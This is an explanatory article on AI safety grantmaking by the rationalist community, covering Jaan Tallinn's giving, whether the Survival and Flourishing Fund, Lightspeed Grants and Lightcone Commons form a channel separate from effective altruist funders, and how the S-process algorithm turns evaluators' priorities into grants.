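# Rationalist-run grantmaking in AI safety: Lightspeed Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

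## Who the funders are, and how to tell whether a funding channel is separate

In rationalist-run grantmaking, people from the rationalist community, which grew up around the web forum LessWrong, advise wealthy donors on what to fund. Most of the money has come from the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and most of it goes to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds this way since 2019. Lightspeed Grants did the same in 2023, and Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that over $100 million passed through the software behind SFF and Lightspeed Grants.

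Much of the other funding for AI safety comes from donors and organisations with roots in effective altruism, a neighbouring movement. An applicant rejected by one funder has a real second chance only if the next funder draws on different money or judges applications differently. So it matters whether the rationalist-run programmes form a separate funding channel (a route from donor to recipient with its own money, decision-makers and recipients) or distribute the same money through different people.

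### Two communities that share people

The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the dangers of AI, which appeared first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did early work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and helped build the grantmaking software.

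Effective altruism is more directly about giving. It took shape on American and British university campuses in the early 2010s, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), and it encourages its members to donate a large part of their income to priority causes, including pandemic prevention, nuclear security and, above all, the threats from advanced AI. The movement lost one of its biggest donors in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, described the movement as still recovering almost four years later.

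Some people have worked in both rationalist and effective altruist organizations. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, which Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* describes as making grants on effective altruist principles. Caleb Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons alongside Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The Long-Term Future Fund is open to funding both rationalist and effective altruist community building.

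Labels are also a poor guide because people drop them. InternetUA reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, pledged to give away part of his income through Giving What We Can, an effective altruism group, but now says he is not an effective altruist. How he describes himself therefore won't settle which channel any future funding from him belongs to.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa (World Economic Forum, *Jaan Tallinn*), and he sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. Later investments made him far richer. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) put his fortune at $900 million in 2019, most of it in cryptocurrency. In November 2026 the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости put his assets at €15.5 billion, after Anthropic, in which he was an early investor, went public (*Состояние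 Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic*, 2026).

Tallinn became interested in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, through the rationalists. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a conversation at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, he traced his interest to Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. The argument that persuaded him was recursive self-improvement: an AI system that gets better at designing AI systems could outpace its makers until they can no longer switch it off. He said he had looked for flaws in the argument, as he would look for bugs in a program, and had found none. By 2018 he had backed between 10 and 20 organisations and projects over about ten years. He gave seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, then gave more if they stayed and became productive. He also co-founded the Centre for the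 Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

In 2017 he decided to scale up his giving. His half-joking reason was that the human economy might not survive human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money when money stopped mattering. He asked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Andrew Critch, who worked there, to help him turn his giving into an institution. Critch later helped develop the software that SFF uses.

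The introduction to the 2018 transcript says Tallinn had been an effective altruist "for many years". On stage he told would-be donors to follow the advice of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, and said that the most effective work would probably come from effective altruist organisations or other nonprofits. He therefore has ties to both the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and any account that places him in only one assumes its conclusion.

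Tallinn's giving since 2020 is fairly well documented. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a commitment for 2020 to 2024 whose size depended on the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 he committed 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100), or $42 million. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported that his donations that year paid for $51 million of grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. After the pledge ended, he funded more than $4 million in new grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to SFF's round for that year.

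SFF accounts for only part of Tallinn's giving. In an online discussion of Anthropic's early backers, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he wrote that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's list of grants. The 2024 figures are roughly consistent with this. SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total of $23.96 million for two rounds that year, a little under half of his $51 million in grants. The comparison is rough because other donors have joined some SFF rounds and payments can slip from one year into the next. Still, findings about SFF don't automatically hold for Tallinn's giving as a whole. In the same discussion, he called illiquidity a big constraint on how much he could give. Anthropic's listing may ease that constraint. At the 2024 level, his yearly grants would be roughly 0.3% of his present wealth.

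Tallinn also publishes his priorities. A critic in that discussion reviewed the list (liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, certification of data centres, speed limits and a global off-switch) and thought most of the items were too intricate to put real pressure on AI companies. Tallinn answered that the page was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update". His grants range well beyond that list. Habryka writes that most of the money goes to aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping superintelligent AI, while the rest has included longevity research, a pronatalist organisation and a campaign to give rivers legal rights. Habryka attributes this range to Tallinn's habit of recruiting people with very different outlooks and giving them a lot of latitude. If that is right, the people he recruits are a better guide to where the money will go than his stated priorities.

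### Moskovitz, Tuna and the effective altruist funders

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff. The couple work instead with Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and adviser that they co-founded and that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. "Good Ventures money" and "a Coefficient Giving grant" usually refer to the same money, because the foundation pays for grants that Coefficient Giving's staff choose.

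The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is much smaller. It collects donations from within the effective altruism movement and makes mostly small grants, many of them for AI safety. Caleb Parikh manages both the LTFF and a sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund).

Yearly AI safety spending is hard to compare strictly because Open Philanthropy puts some of its AI safety grants under headings that do not mention AI. It lists grants individually, across causes that include cage-free egg campaigns and rheumatic heart disease. Its grants of $1,647,005 for the London Initiative for Safe AI and $77,000 for AI Safety Argentina are both listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Anyone adding up an AI safety total has to decide how much of such headings to count.

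Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. That grant is larger than the total SFF recommended in its main 2025 round, which was $34.33 million based on the sum of the categories in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SFF's first round, at the end of 2019, came to $2.01 million, and SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The LTFF planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the ARM Fund planned about the same. At his 2024 rate of giving, Tallinn would need almost a century to match what Moskovitz and Tuna have already given to all causes.

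These proportions may not last. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this projection was conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has now done so, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would be far more than any sum in this section.

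### Funders, recommenders and fiscal sponsors

Three roles are easy to run together, because a single grant announcement may mention all of them.

Tallinn is the only funder in SFF's 2026 rounds. Lightcone Commons has several, and any of them can join or leave during a round.

A recommender, called an evaluator at Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons, reads applications and states how much each should get. Recommenders don't spend their own money, and their power depends on how closely the funder follows their recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) draws up a list of candidates with the funder, then invites people to serve. Software combines the recommenders' stated priorities into one list of grants. SFF also has "speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks to make quick grants on their own judgement. They matter more than their small budgets suggest, since SFF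 states that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had first won a speculation grant.

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives a grant on behalf of a project without charitable status. It takes legal responsibility for the money and passes it on, but normally has no say in whether the project deserved the grant. SFF will not recommend money to an independent researcher without a sponsor, and the agreement must be in place before the researcher applies. Lightcone Commons arranges sponsorship itself for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, so a researcher without institutional connections can apply there directly but not to SFF.

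### Four tests of separateness

Each of the programmes can face the same four questions:

1. Money: whose is it?
2. Choice: who picks the grants, and can the donor overrule them?
3. Recipients: who gets the grants, and do effective altruist funders pay them too?
4. Counterfactual: what would have happened to the projects, and to the money, without the channel?

The money test depends on whose money funds a programme, regardless of the donor's beliefs. Coefficient Giving has no claim on Tallinn's personal wealth, so a programme funded by his donations passes even though he has spoken at effective altruist conferences. A programme fails to the extent that Moskovitz, Tuna or the LTFF fund it. Several donors can contribute to one round, so the result will often be a percentage.

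It is harder to tell who chooses the grants, because a donor can influence the choice without vetoing anything. Tallinn helps select SFF's recommenders and enters his own numbers, which count alongside theirs in the final result. SFF also warns that some recommended grants may fall through if he finds them too difficult or time-consuming to complete. At Lightcone Commons, Habryka promises that "Funders maintain full control over their funds", though no funder can block another's grant. We learn little from these formal powers until we know how often donors use them. A donor who can refuse grants but never does has handed the decision to other people, and it then matters a good deal whether those people are MIRI researchers or the head of the LTFF.

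To see how far two funders' recipients overlap, one can compare their grant lists. Overlap is better measured in dollars than in number of recipients, since one large grant can outweigh thirty small ones. A list may name a fiscal sponsor instead of the project it sponsors. An organisation can also appear on both lists because one funder dropped it and the other stepped in, which, if anything, suggests the funders are separate. Low overlap is strong evidence that two funders judge differently. Two careful funders could each conclude that Redwood Research is worth supporting, so high overlap is weaker evidence that they are the same.

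Whether a grantee would have found the money elsewhere matters most, but it is also the least documented. In a reply to Tallinn's overview for 2024, a commenter thanks him on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, and says the project "got off the ground in significant part thanks to you". That is good evidence that his money reached the project early, but it doesn't show whether another funder would have stepped in without him, and the grantee may not know. Better evidence would be a rejection from an effective altruist funder before the grant, or a budget gap that stayed open until the grant arrived.

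The answers can differ for a single fund. Suppose Marta, a shipping heiress with no link to either community, puts $3 million into a new AI safety fund. She appoints three evaluators, two of whom work for the LTFF, and promises to pay for whatever they recommend. They give $2.4 million to four groups that Coefficient Giving already supports and $600,000 to a new group that every other funder has turned down.

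Marta's fund passes the money test. It fails on choice, because staff of an effective altruist funder hold the majority and she has given up her right to overrule them. It mostly fails on recipients, because 80% of the dollars go to groups that Coefficient Giving also funds. The counterfactual depends on how Coefficient Giving responds. If it keeps its grants steady, the four groups gain $2.4 million. If it sees their budgets filling up and cuts its grants by the same amount, they gain nothing, and Coefficient Giving can spend the $2.4 million on another project of its choosing. Marta would then, in effect, have paid for that project, and only her remaining $600,000 would have funded something that existing funders were not already going to fund.

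## How the S-process turns evaluators' priorities into grants

A donor who gives through a foundation usually sets a general direction and leaves the details to the staff. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with the S-process, in which several recommenders each say how they would spend every possible budget and then compete to convince the donor. The "S" stands for simulation. Before any money moves, the funder can see which grants would follow from trusting one recommender more and another less. SFF, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons all use some version of this method, so the details of the calculation determine how much choice a donor gives up at each.

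### Who built it

Habryka and Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF, both claim some credit for building the S-process. Habryka told Austin Chen, in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), that he "historically built the S-process" and worked closely with SFF on it. In *Lightcone Commons* he credits his own team together with Andrew Critch, Survival and Flourishing Corp and others. In a job advertisement, *Job openings*, the company presents the software as its own work and names Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute among the users. In another, *Full-Stack Software Engineer Position*, it seeks someone who knows game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people whose aims conflict.

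The software now has two versions. Survival and Flourishing Corp maintains the one SFF uses, and Lightcone runs its own platform. Habryka wants Lightcone's platform to have nearly the same features as SFF's but some different rules.

### From curves to grants

Evaluators start by reading applications. In 2026 SFF asked its recommenders to skim about 200 and form an opinion on at least 50. For each project she takes seriously, an evaluator draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do once the project already has a given amount. The first $50,000 might pay a researcher's salary and the tenth $50,000 might pay for an office nobody needs, so the SFF software only accepts curves that stay level or fall. In early rounds recommenders set three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how sharply the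 curve bends in between. (This gave applicants a reason to ask for large sums, since a curve that reaches zero later falls more slowly.)

Suppose an evaluator draws straight lines for two projects. The first dollar to P is worth 10 points, and the value falls to zero at $400,000. The first dollar to Q is worth 5 points, and the value falls to zero at $200,000. If P already has x thousand dollars and Q has y thousand, the next dollar is worth

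10 − x/40 at P, and 5 − y/40 at Q.

The software calculates the grant sizes, so the evaluator never enters them. It gives each successive dollar to the project where that dollar is worth more. With a budget of $300,000, P receives the first $200,000, by which point its next dollar is worth only 5 points. The next dollar is then worth the same at either project, and they share the remaining $100,000 equally, so P ends with $250,000 and Q with $50,000. With a budget of $100,000, Q would get nothing.

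The points have no fixed unit. If she had scored both projects ten times higher, the grants would be identical. Her curves therefore show the order in which she would fund things, but not whether she likes P more than a colleague does. Lightcone Commons asks for this order directly, by having evaluators say how they would distribute the money if they were the only funder in the round. The order should run well past the evaluator's expected budget, because funders settle the budgets at the end and because some of the money comes back, as the next part explains.

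Curves are easy to get wrong. A recommender in SFF's 2026 round reports in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that several colleagues had drawn curves that did not match their views. One, an experienced evaluator, had every applicant's marginal value reaching zero by $1.7 million, and changed some of the curves after the critic objected. Another recommender, who thought they might be the evaluator described, replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism. Only one organisation was recommended more than $1.7 million in 2025, so a mistake of this kind would affect only the few largest grants.

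Funders draw similar curves for evaluators. A funder might value the first million dollars allocated by Alice more than any money allocated by Bob, and value the two equally after that. In the simulation, each dollar goes to the evaluator the funder values most at that point, and then to the project that evaluator values most. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can also rank projects directly, in addition to evaluators or instead of them.

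Evaluators then debate the provisional results and revise their curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), recommenders choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can back as many as they like, and update the simulation until their last meeting ends. Lightcone Commons has no required meetings, though Habryka expects funders to send less money through evaluators who never talk to anyone.

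Funders make the final decisions. Habryka told Chen that a funder sees what each extra million dollars would fund, then uses a final slider to commit one million, three million or nothing. Lightspeed Grants also let funders pull out completely after reading the evaluations. SFF's funders can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the round did not endorse. When one of the several funders on Lightcone Commons makes a change, all the others can respond, and the round normally closes only when each has approved their own allocation. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

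So the donor keeps far more power than Marta did when she promised to pay for whatever her evaluators recommended. The evaluators set the priorities, but the donor sees which grants each set of priorities would lead to before deciding how much weight to give it.

### Splitting the bill

When two evaluators want to fund the same project, it gets twice what it needs if each funds it in full, but it may get nothing if each waits for the other. Habryka calls this waiting standoff "donor-chicken".

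In SFF's 2023 description, the recommenders take turns. On each turn, the software lets one recommender allocate a small amount ($1,000 in early rounds) to whatever that person values most, given what every project has received so far. This continues until the budgets run out.

The Lightspeed Grants announcement sets out a different procedure, based on refunds, which its designers chose after trying many variations:

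1. Work out what each evaluator would fund with their assigned budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, refund the excess. If four of them each give $1,000, the project keeps $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back.
3. Let each evaluator spend the refund on whatever comes next in their own order, again ignoring everyone else.
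4. Repeat until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, have $300,000 each. Both want project X to get $200,000 first. After that, A wants $200,000 for Y and B wants $200,000 for Z. On the first pass, each puts $200,000 into X and the remaining $100,000 into their second choice. X now has $400,000, twice what either wanted it to have, so each gets $100,000 back. A adds that to Y and B adds it to Z.

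| Project | First pass | After refunds |
|---|---|---|
| X | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Y | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Z | $100,000 | $200,000 |

No overlaps remain, and the two evaluators have spent their combined $600,000. A majority vote would have funded only X, the one project both support, and left $400,000 unspent. Under the S-process, because both evaluators support X, each has more money left for the project the other doesn't want.

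Taking turns gives the same result here, because A and B reach X at the same time and fill it together. The results differ if B prefers Z to X and ranks another project, W, third. If they take turns, A fills X alone while B fills Z. X is full when B gets to it, so B's last $100,000 goes to W, and A has only $100,000 left for Y. With refunds, B still pays for half of X, because B's share depends on whether B's money would reach X, not on who funds X first. X, Y and Z again end with $200,000 each.

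### When budgets differ

Lightcone Commons also splits costs, but in proportion to total budgets. Say A now has $400,000 and B has $200,000, and both want X to get $150,000 in total before they fund anything else. A pays $100,000 and B pays $50,000, a quarter of each budget, which leaves A $300,000 and B $150,000 for other projects. If they had split the cost equally, as the Lightspeed refunds seem to imply, each would have paid $75,000, which is more than a third of B's budget but less than a fifth of A's.

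A and B may also want X to get different amounts. If B thinks X should get only $90,000, the two share the first $90,000 two to one, so A pays $60,000 and B pays $30,000. A then covers the remaining $60,000 alone.

The same rule applies between funders. When Tallinn and Moskovitz both want to fund a project through Lightcone Commons, each pays part of the cost, which leaves the other more money for his next choice. Marta's grants could do the same for Coefficient Giving.

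The software keeps track of these effects within a round, but it can't do so for funders who aren't taking part. The critic in *SFF is very suboptimal* thinks SFF recommenders pay too little attention to whether their grants replace money from Good Ventures, which in many cases would be happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds. Two separate S-process rounds can also give the same applicants too much. Lightspeed and SFF ran at the same time in 2023 with similar applicants, so the organisers settled Lightspeed's amounts first and entered them into the SFF round.

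In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges as another way of taking outside money into account. An applicant could accept some of its funding on condition that other donors gave too, and the algorithm raised the applicant's evaluation to reflect the money those donors would have to give. At the lowest matching rate, an organisation has to raise $4 for every $1 it claims. The boost makes sense if the $4 is new money, but much less if those donors would have given anyway. The same critic guesses that most recommenders don't really understand how the pledges work, and says SFF explained the details only at the very end of the process. Habryka has dropped the automatic boost from Lightcone Commons and lets evaluators judge what a match is worth.

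### One enthusiast is enough

A project needs only one evaluator to rank it high enough, provided that a funder gives that evaluator enough money, and the other evaluators can't outvote it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says this in its announcements, and adds that the list of grants does not especially represent the "average" opinion of the group. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000. Critics of a grant can try to change its supporters' minds or persuade the funder to trust those supporters less, but in the calculation itself, objecting to a grant has the same effect as being indifferent to it.

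The list is also a poor guide to what each evaluator likes best. SFF divided its 2025 recommenders into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks, Fairness and Freedom, of three each. All $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation came from the Fairness Track. The other nine recommenders may also have liked the foundation but run out of money before reaching it on their lists.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) introduced a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It partly offsets the influence of individual enthusiasm, because it can help a project that many recommenders like moderately and none puts near the top. In 2024, the Future Society's entire $97,000 came through the synthetic mean rather than the three tracks. Each recommender's points have their own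 scale, which makes averaging awkward, so in 2025 SFF weighted the curves to give every recommender equal influence. The synthetic mean accounted for about 9% of the money recommended in 2024 and 10% in 2025, so most of the funding still depended on individual enthusiasm.

That makes the funder's opinion of the evaluators very important. Before the 2025 round, SFF estimated that the Fairness and Freedom Tracks would each recommend between $2 million and $4 million. Fairness ended with $1.8 million and Freedom with $13.99 million. The recommenders' curves determined which projects received that money, but Tallinn had a large say in how much each recommender could allocate. A funder can thus change the list of grants substantially by moving money from one evaluator to another, without rejecting any grants.

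### Understating interest in a popular project

Sharing costs gives evaluators a reason to lie about their priorities. In the earlier example, A and B each have $300,000 and both think X is the best project. If B expects A to fund X, B can leave it off the list and name Z and then W instead. A then pays the whole $200,000 for X and has only $100,000 left for Y, while B gives $200,000 to Z and $100,000 to W. X still gets its full grant, but B has in effect moved $100,000 from A's second choice, Y, to W. If A also leaves X off, X gets nothing, even though both evaluators think it deserves money most.

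The temptation is stronger when evaluators take turns, because B doesn't have to leave X out. Putting it second can be enough to make A pay for all of it, as the earlier example showed. Under the refund rule, B would still have had to pay half. Refunds reduce the opportunity for this kind of manipulation but don't eliminate it.

Habryka raised the problem in his conversation with Chen. He said that funders go last and should take some responsibility for checking whether an evaluator has ranked an organisation low because others were going to pay for it. A funder who spots this can send less money through that evaluator. Lightcone Commons makes the check easier by showing every evaluator's funding order to all funders and evaluators by default. It also asks evaluators what they would do as the only funder, so leaving out a favourite project because others will cover it is plainly a false answer.

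This is a good reply to clumsy gaming, since anyone can see the contradiction if B praises X in a debate and then leaves it off the list. But a funder can see only the ranking, and B could sincerely think X is overrated. Lightcone Commons encourages but doesn't require evaluators to explain their rankings. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators set aside about ten hours for the whole round, which leaves little time to look for strategic omissions among hundreds of applications. Open rankings also help an evaluator who is gaming the process, because they show which projects other people are likely to support.

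Uncertainty about budgets gives evaluators some reason not to rely on each other to fund their favourite projects. B doesn't know until the end how much money A will have, and if the funder cuts A's budget, X may go short. The 2026 critic complains that even SFF's recommenders have little idea how much each applicant will receive. That is frustrating for anyone planning a budget, but it also makes relying on another evaluator risky.

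### How speculation grants fit in

SFF takes five months after the application deadline to make funding decisions, according to the same critic. Speculation grants reach projects much sooner, and speculators approved more than $8 million of them in April and May 2026. According to SFF's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, the round would settle these grants later.

For an ordinary grant, if the round's recommendation is larger than the speculation grant, the project receives the difference. Otherwise, it keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more. In 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation had a speculation grant of $130,000 and a recommendation of $777,000, which left $647,000 to pay. The Secure AI Project had already been granted $520,000 when it received a recommendation of $383,000, so it kept $137,000 more than the recommenders would have given it. In 2023, SFF had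 applied the same rule to $1 million that Tallinn gave on his own to a group at MIT.

Speculation grants can be far larger than the amount later recommended. In 2024, one research group at the Australian National University had received $480,000 in speculation grants, but its recommended amount was $32,000. Across all the organisations on that year's list, speculation grants exceeded the recommendations by $0.85 million, while a further $3.99 million fell within them. Speculators and recommenders therefore agreed on most of the money, although a recommender who knows that a speculator has already backed a project may be more inclined to approve it.

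Lightcone Commons calls its speculators direct grantors and adjusts their budgets according to what the next round allocates to the projects they funded. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $50,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. If the round allocates nothing, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor has that much less to give next time, unless a funder makes up some of the loss. Habryka encourages funders to do so when a project narrowly missed being funded, and to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out especially well.

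Lightspeed called its version venture grants. These drew on the balances of SFF's own speculators, and the organisers planned to raise or lower each speculator's budget according to how valuable their grants looked in the full round. Under rules like these, a speculator who wants to keep making grants has to back projects that later evaluators will also like. SFF's speculators have to predict this without knowing who the round's recommenders will be.

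## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first rounds, 2019 to 2022

SFF began with no speculation grants and very little software. At the end of 2019 its recommenders were still entering their curves in a spreadsheet. Two years later they were directing almost $20 million a year. One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, complained in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that effective altruism had largely captured the round he served in.

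### Out of BERI

Before SFF existed, Tallinn gave some of his money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which used it to fund a grant programme for organisations. In 2019 BERI put about $2 million from that programme into starting SFF, according to SFF. Critch, who had co-founded BERI, set up the new fund with Tallinn's support. He came from the core of the rationalist community, having also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and worked as a research fellow at MIRI.

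SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because donors make the grants, but in its first two years it also had its own money in a donor-advised fund (an account at a larger charity, whose holder recommends where the money goes). SFF made six grants worth $880,000 from this money in the third quarter of 2019. The $2.01 million round followed at the end of the year. Tallinn paid $1.09 million of it directly, as SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) records, and SFF paid the rest.

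The fund looked for applicants among effective altruists from the start, posting notices on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2019) described the fund as taking over a significant part of BERI's grantmaking. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) mentioned a fairly high acceptance rate and encouraged anyone working on "EA issues like existential risks" to apply.

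### Tallinn's share

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its grants by round and donor. Adding them up, and including Tallinn's own grants from late 2019, which the list omits, gives these yearly totals:

| Year | Total | Tallinn directly | SFF's own account | Other donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.89 million | $1.09 million | $1.80 million | – |
| 2020 | $5.43 million | $3.63 million | $1.30 million | $0.50 million |
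| 2021 | $19.37 million | $18.37 million | – | $0.99 million |
| 2022 | $18.22 million | $18.22 million | – | – |

The other donors were Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and the Casey and Family Foundation. McCaleb gave $250,000 in each round of 2020 and about the same in each round of 2021. The foundation made a single grant of $500,000, to Lightcone, in late 2021. Tallinn paid 95% of the total in 2021 and all of it in 2022.

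Over the four years, he directly supplied 90% of about $46 million. Counting the $2 million that reached SFF through BERI raises his share to 94%. Neither Good Ventures nor the LTFF appears as a donor in any of these rounds, so judged by where its money came from, SFF was clearly separate from the effective altruist funders.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, every round paid out at least as much as the fund had forecast, and the last round of 2022 came to $10 million against a forecast of $8 million. Mowshowitz attributed the abundance of money to cryptocurrency, which had enriched several of the largest donors in and around both communities.

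### Who the recommenders were

SFF usually had six recommenders in a round and let each decide whether to go public. In these five rounds, 17 of the 30 places went to people who did:

| Round | Recommenders who gave their names |
|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Andrew Critch, Alex Flint, Oliver Habryka, Eric Rogstad, Alex Zhu |
| Second half of 2020 | Oliver Habryka, Eric Rogstad |
| First half of 2021 | Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka, Ben Hoskin, Adam Marblestone |
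| Second half of 2021 | Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Second half of 2022 | Scott Garrabrant, Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance |

That makes 13 people, since Habryka served four times and Rogstad twice. Several, including Critch and Habryka, had worked at rationalist institutions. Garrabrant was a researcher at MIRI, and Grace led AI Impacts, a forecasting project that received its SFF grants through MIRI. Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, is harder to place in either community.

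Habryka belongs to both communities. He helped to run the LTFF while he was a recommender for SFF, and he co-wrote the LTFF's grant report for July 2021 with four others. Because 13 of the 30 places are anonymous, it isn't possible to tell from the names which community had the majority on any panel.

Mowshowitz knew who the anonymous recommenders in his round were. He says he is not an effective altruist, but that most of the others reasoned largely as effective altruists do, whatever they called themselves, and that only one shared many of his worries about the movement. This is one participant's impression, and he applies the label broadly enough to include Lightcone. Still, it suggests that a panel could include well-known rationalists and judge applications much as an effective altruist fund would.

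### Inside the second round of 2021

Tallinn picked the six recommenders partly at random from his list of candidates, while aiming for varied outlooks and a mix of newcomers and people who had served before. The funders trusted the six to fairly similar degrees. The recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

The six recommenders held four meetings, each lasting hours, and spent many more hours reading applications, doing research and talking to applicants. Mowshowitz found this a lot of time, but far too little for allocating $9.6 million. Nobody could look properly at every reasonable applicant. When a recommender did investigate an organisation, it was usually one person working alone for a few hours. Otherwise, they relied on what they already thought of the people involved, and some six- and seven-figure grants went ahead with, in his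 view, remarkably little to support them. He couldn't have doubled his own hours, so he proposed hiring assistants to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started.

The rules on conflicts of interest were fairly strict. Recommenders reviewed the applications and declared their conflicts, and the group voted on them at the first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or fund the applicant. Mowshowitz had to stand aside for Lightcone, which he thought might be unnecessary, and for the Median Foundation, which he thought was clearly right. He believes his absence cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

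Under the S-process, one recommender's support is enough to fund an applicant, so if a recommender stands aside because of a friendship with an applicant, any of the other five can still fund it. The rules also don't address the goodwill that recommenders may feel towards a colleague's organisation. The largest grant of the round, $1,417,000, went to the LTFF while Habryka was on the panel. If the group voted that he had a conflict, he could not have funded it himself, so at least one other recommender must have wanted to fund it.

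The recommenders disagreed over whether scientific and economic progress is good if it brings dangerous AI sooner. They settled on treating progress as good, but counting it for less because of that worry, unless a project would speed up advanced AI in particular. They also disagreed about Ought, a nonprofit that used the language model GPT-3 to help researchers with tasks such as classifying data. Mowshowitz feared that it would mostly help people who churn out papers, since it did not speed up the hard thinking. Other recommenders knew Ought's staff and trusted them. He later learned that Ought was also testing a theory of alignment, in which people and AI systems break a large problem into small tasks that they can keep safe one by one. He never wanted to fund Ought, but he stopped trying to prevent the grant, and Ought received $542,000.

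The panel also gave up its members' power to veto SFF's public endorsement of a grant. In earlier rounds, any recommender could use this veto to keep a grant off the published list without stopping the money. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone who had the veto and didn't use it would seem to approve of everything on the list, and all six members agreed to drop it. In 2022 SFF instead let recommenders publicly disown a grant, and marked such grants with an asterisk. It used the asterisk once that year, for a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center.

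As a stronger remedy, Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values, visible to everyone, for projects they thought harmful, although he admitted that every formula he had tried for combining such scores gave people bad incentives. He also wanted the process to first fund the projects that most recommenders would support, then divide up the rest of the money, so that nobody would have a reason to leave a shared favourite for someone else to fund.

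### What the process rewarded

Mowshowitz lists ten things that would help an applicant get money, but stresses that he would not like to see applicants do all of them. After applying at all, the most useful was to ask for a lot, because the curves used in the early rounds favoured large requests. By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most a group could plausibly spend. If that was $1 million, the next dollar after $500,000 was still worth half as much as the first. If it was only $200,000, the last part of that sum looked nearly worthless, and a recommender who wanted to give the full amount had to bend the curve so that it no longer reflected their real opinion. SFF was already planning to let recommenders draw any falling curve they liked, which would remove this distortion, but a large request could still influence a recommender's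 idea of what a group needs.

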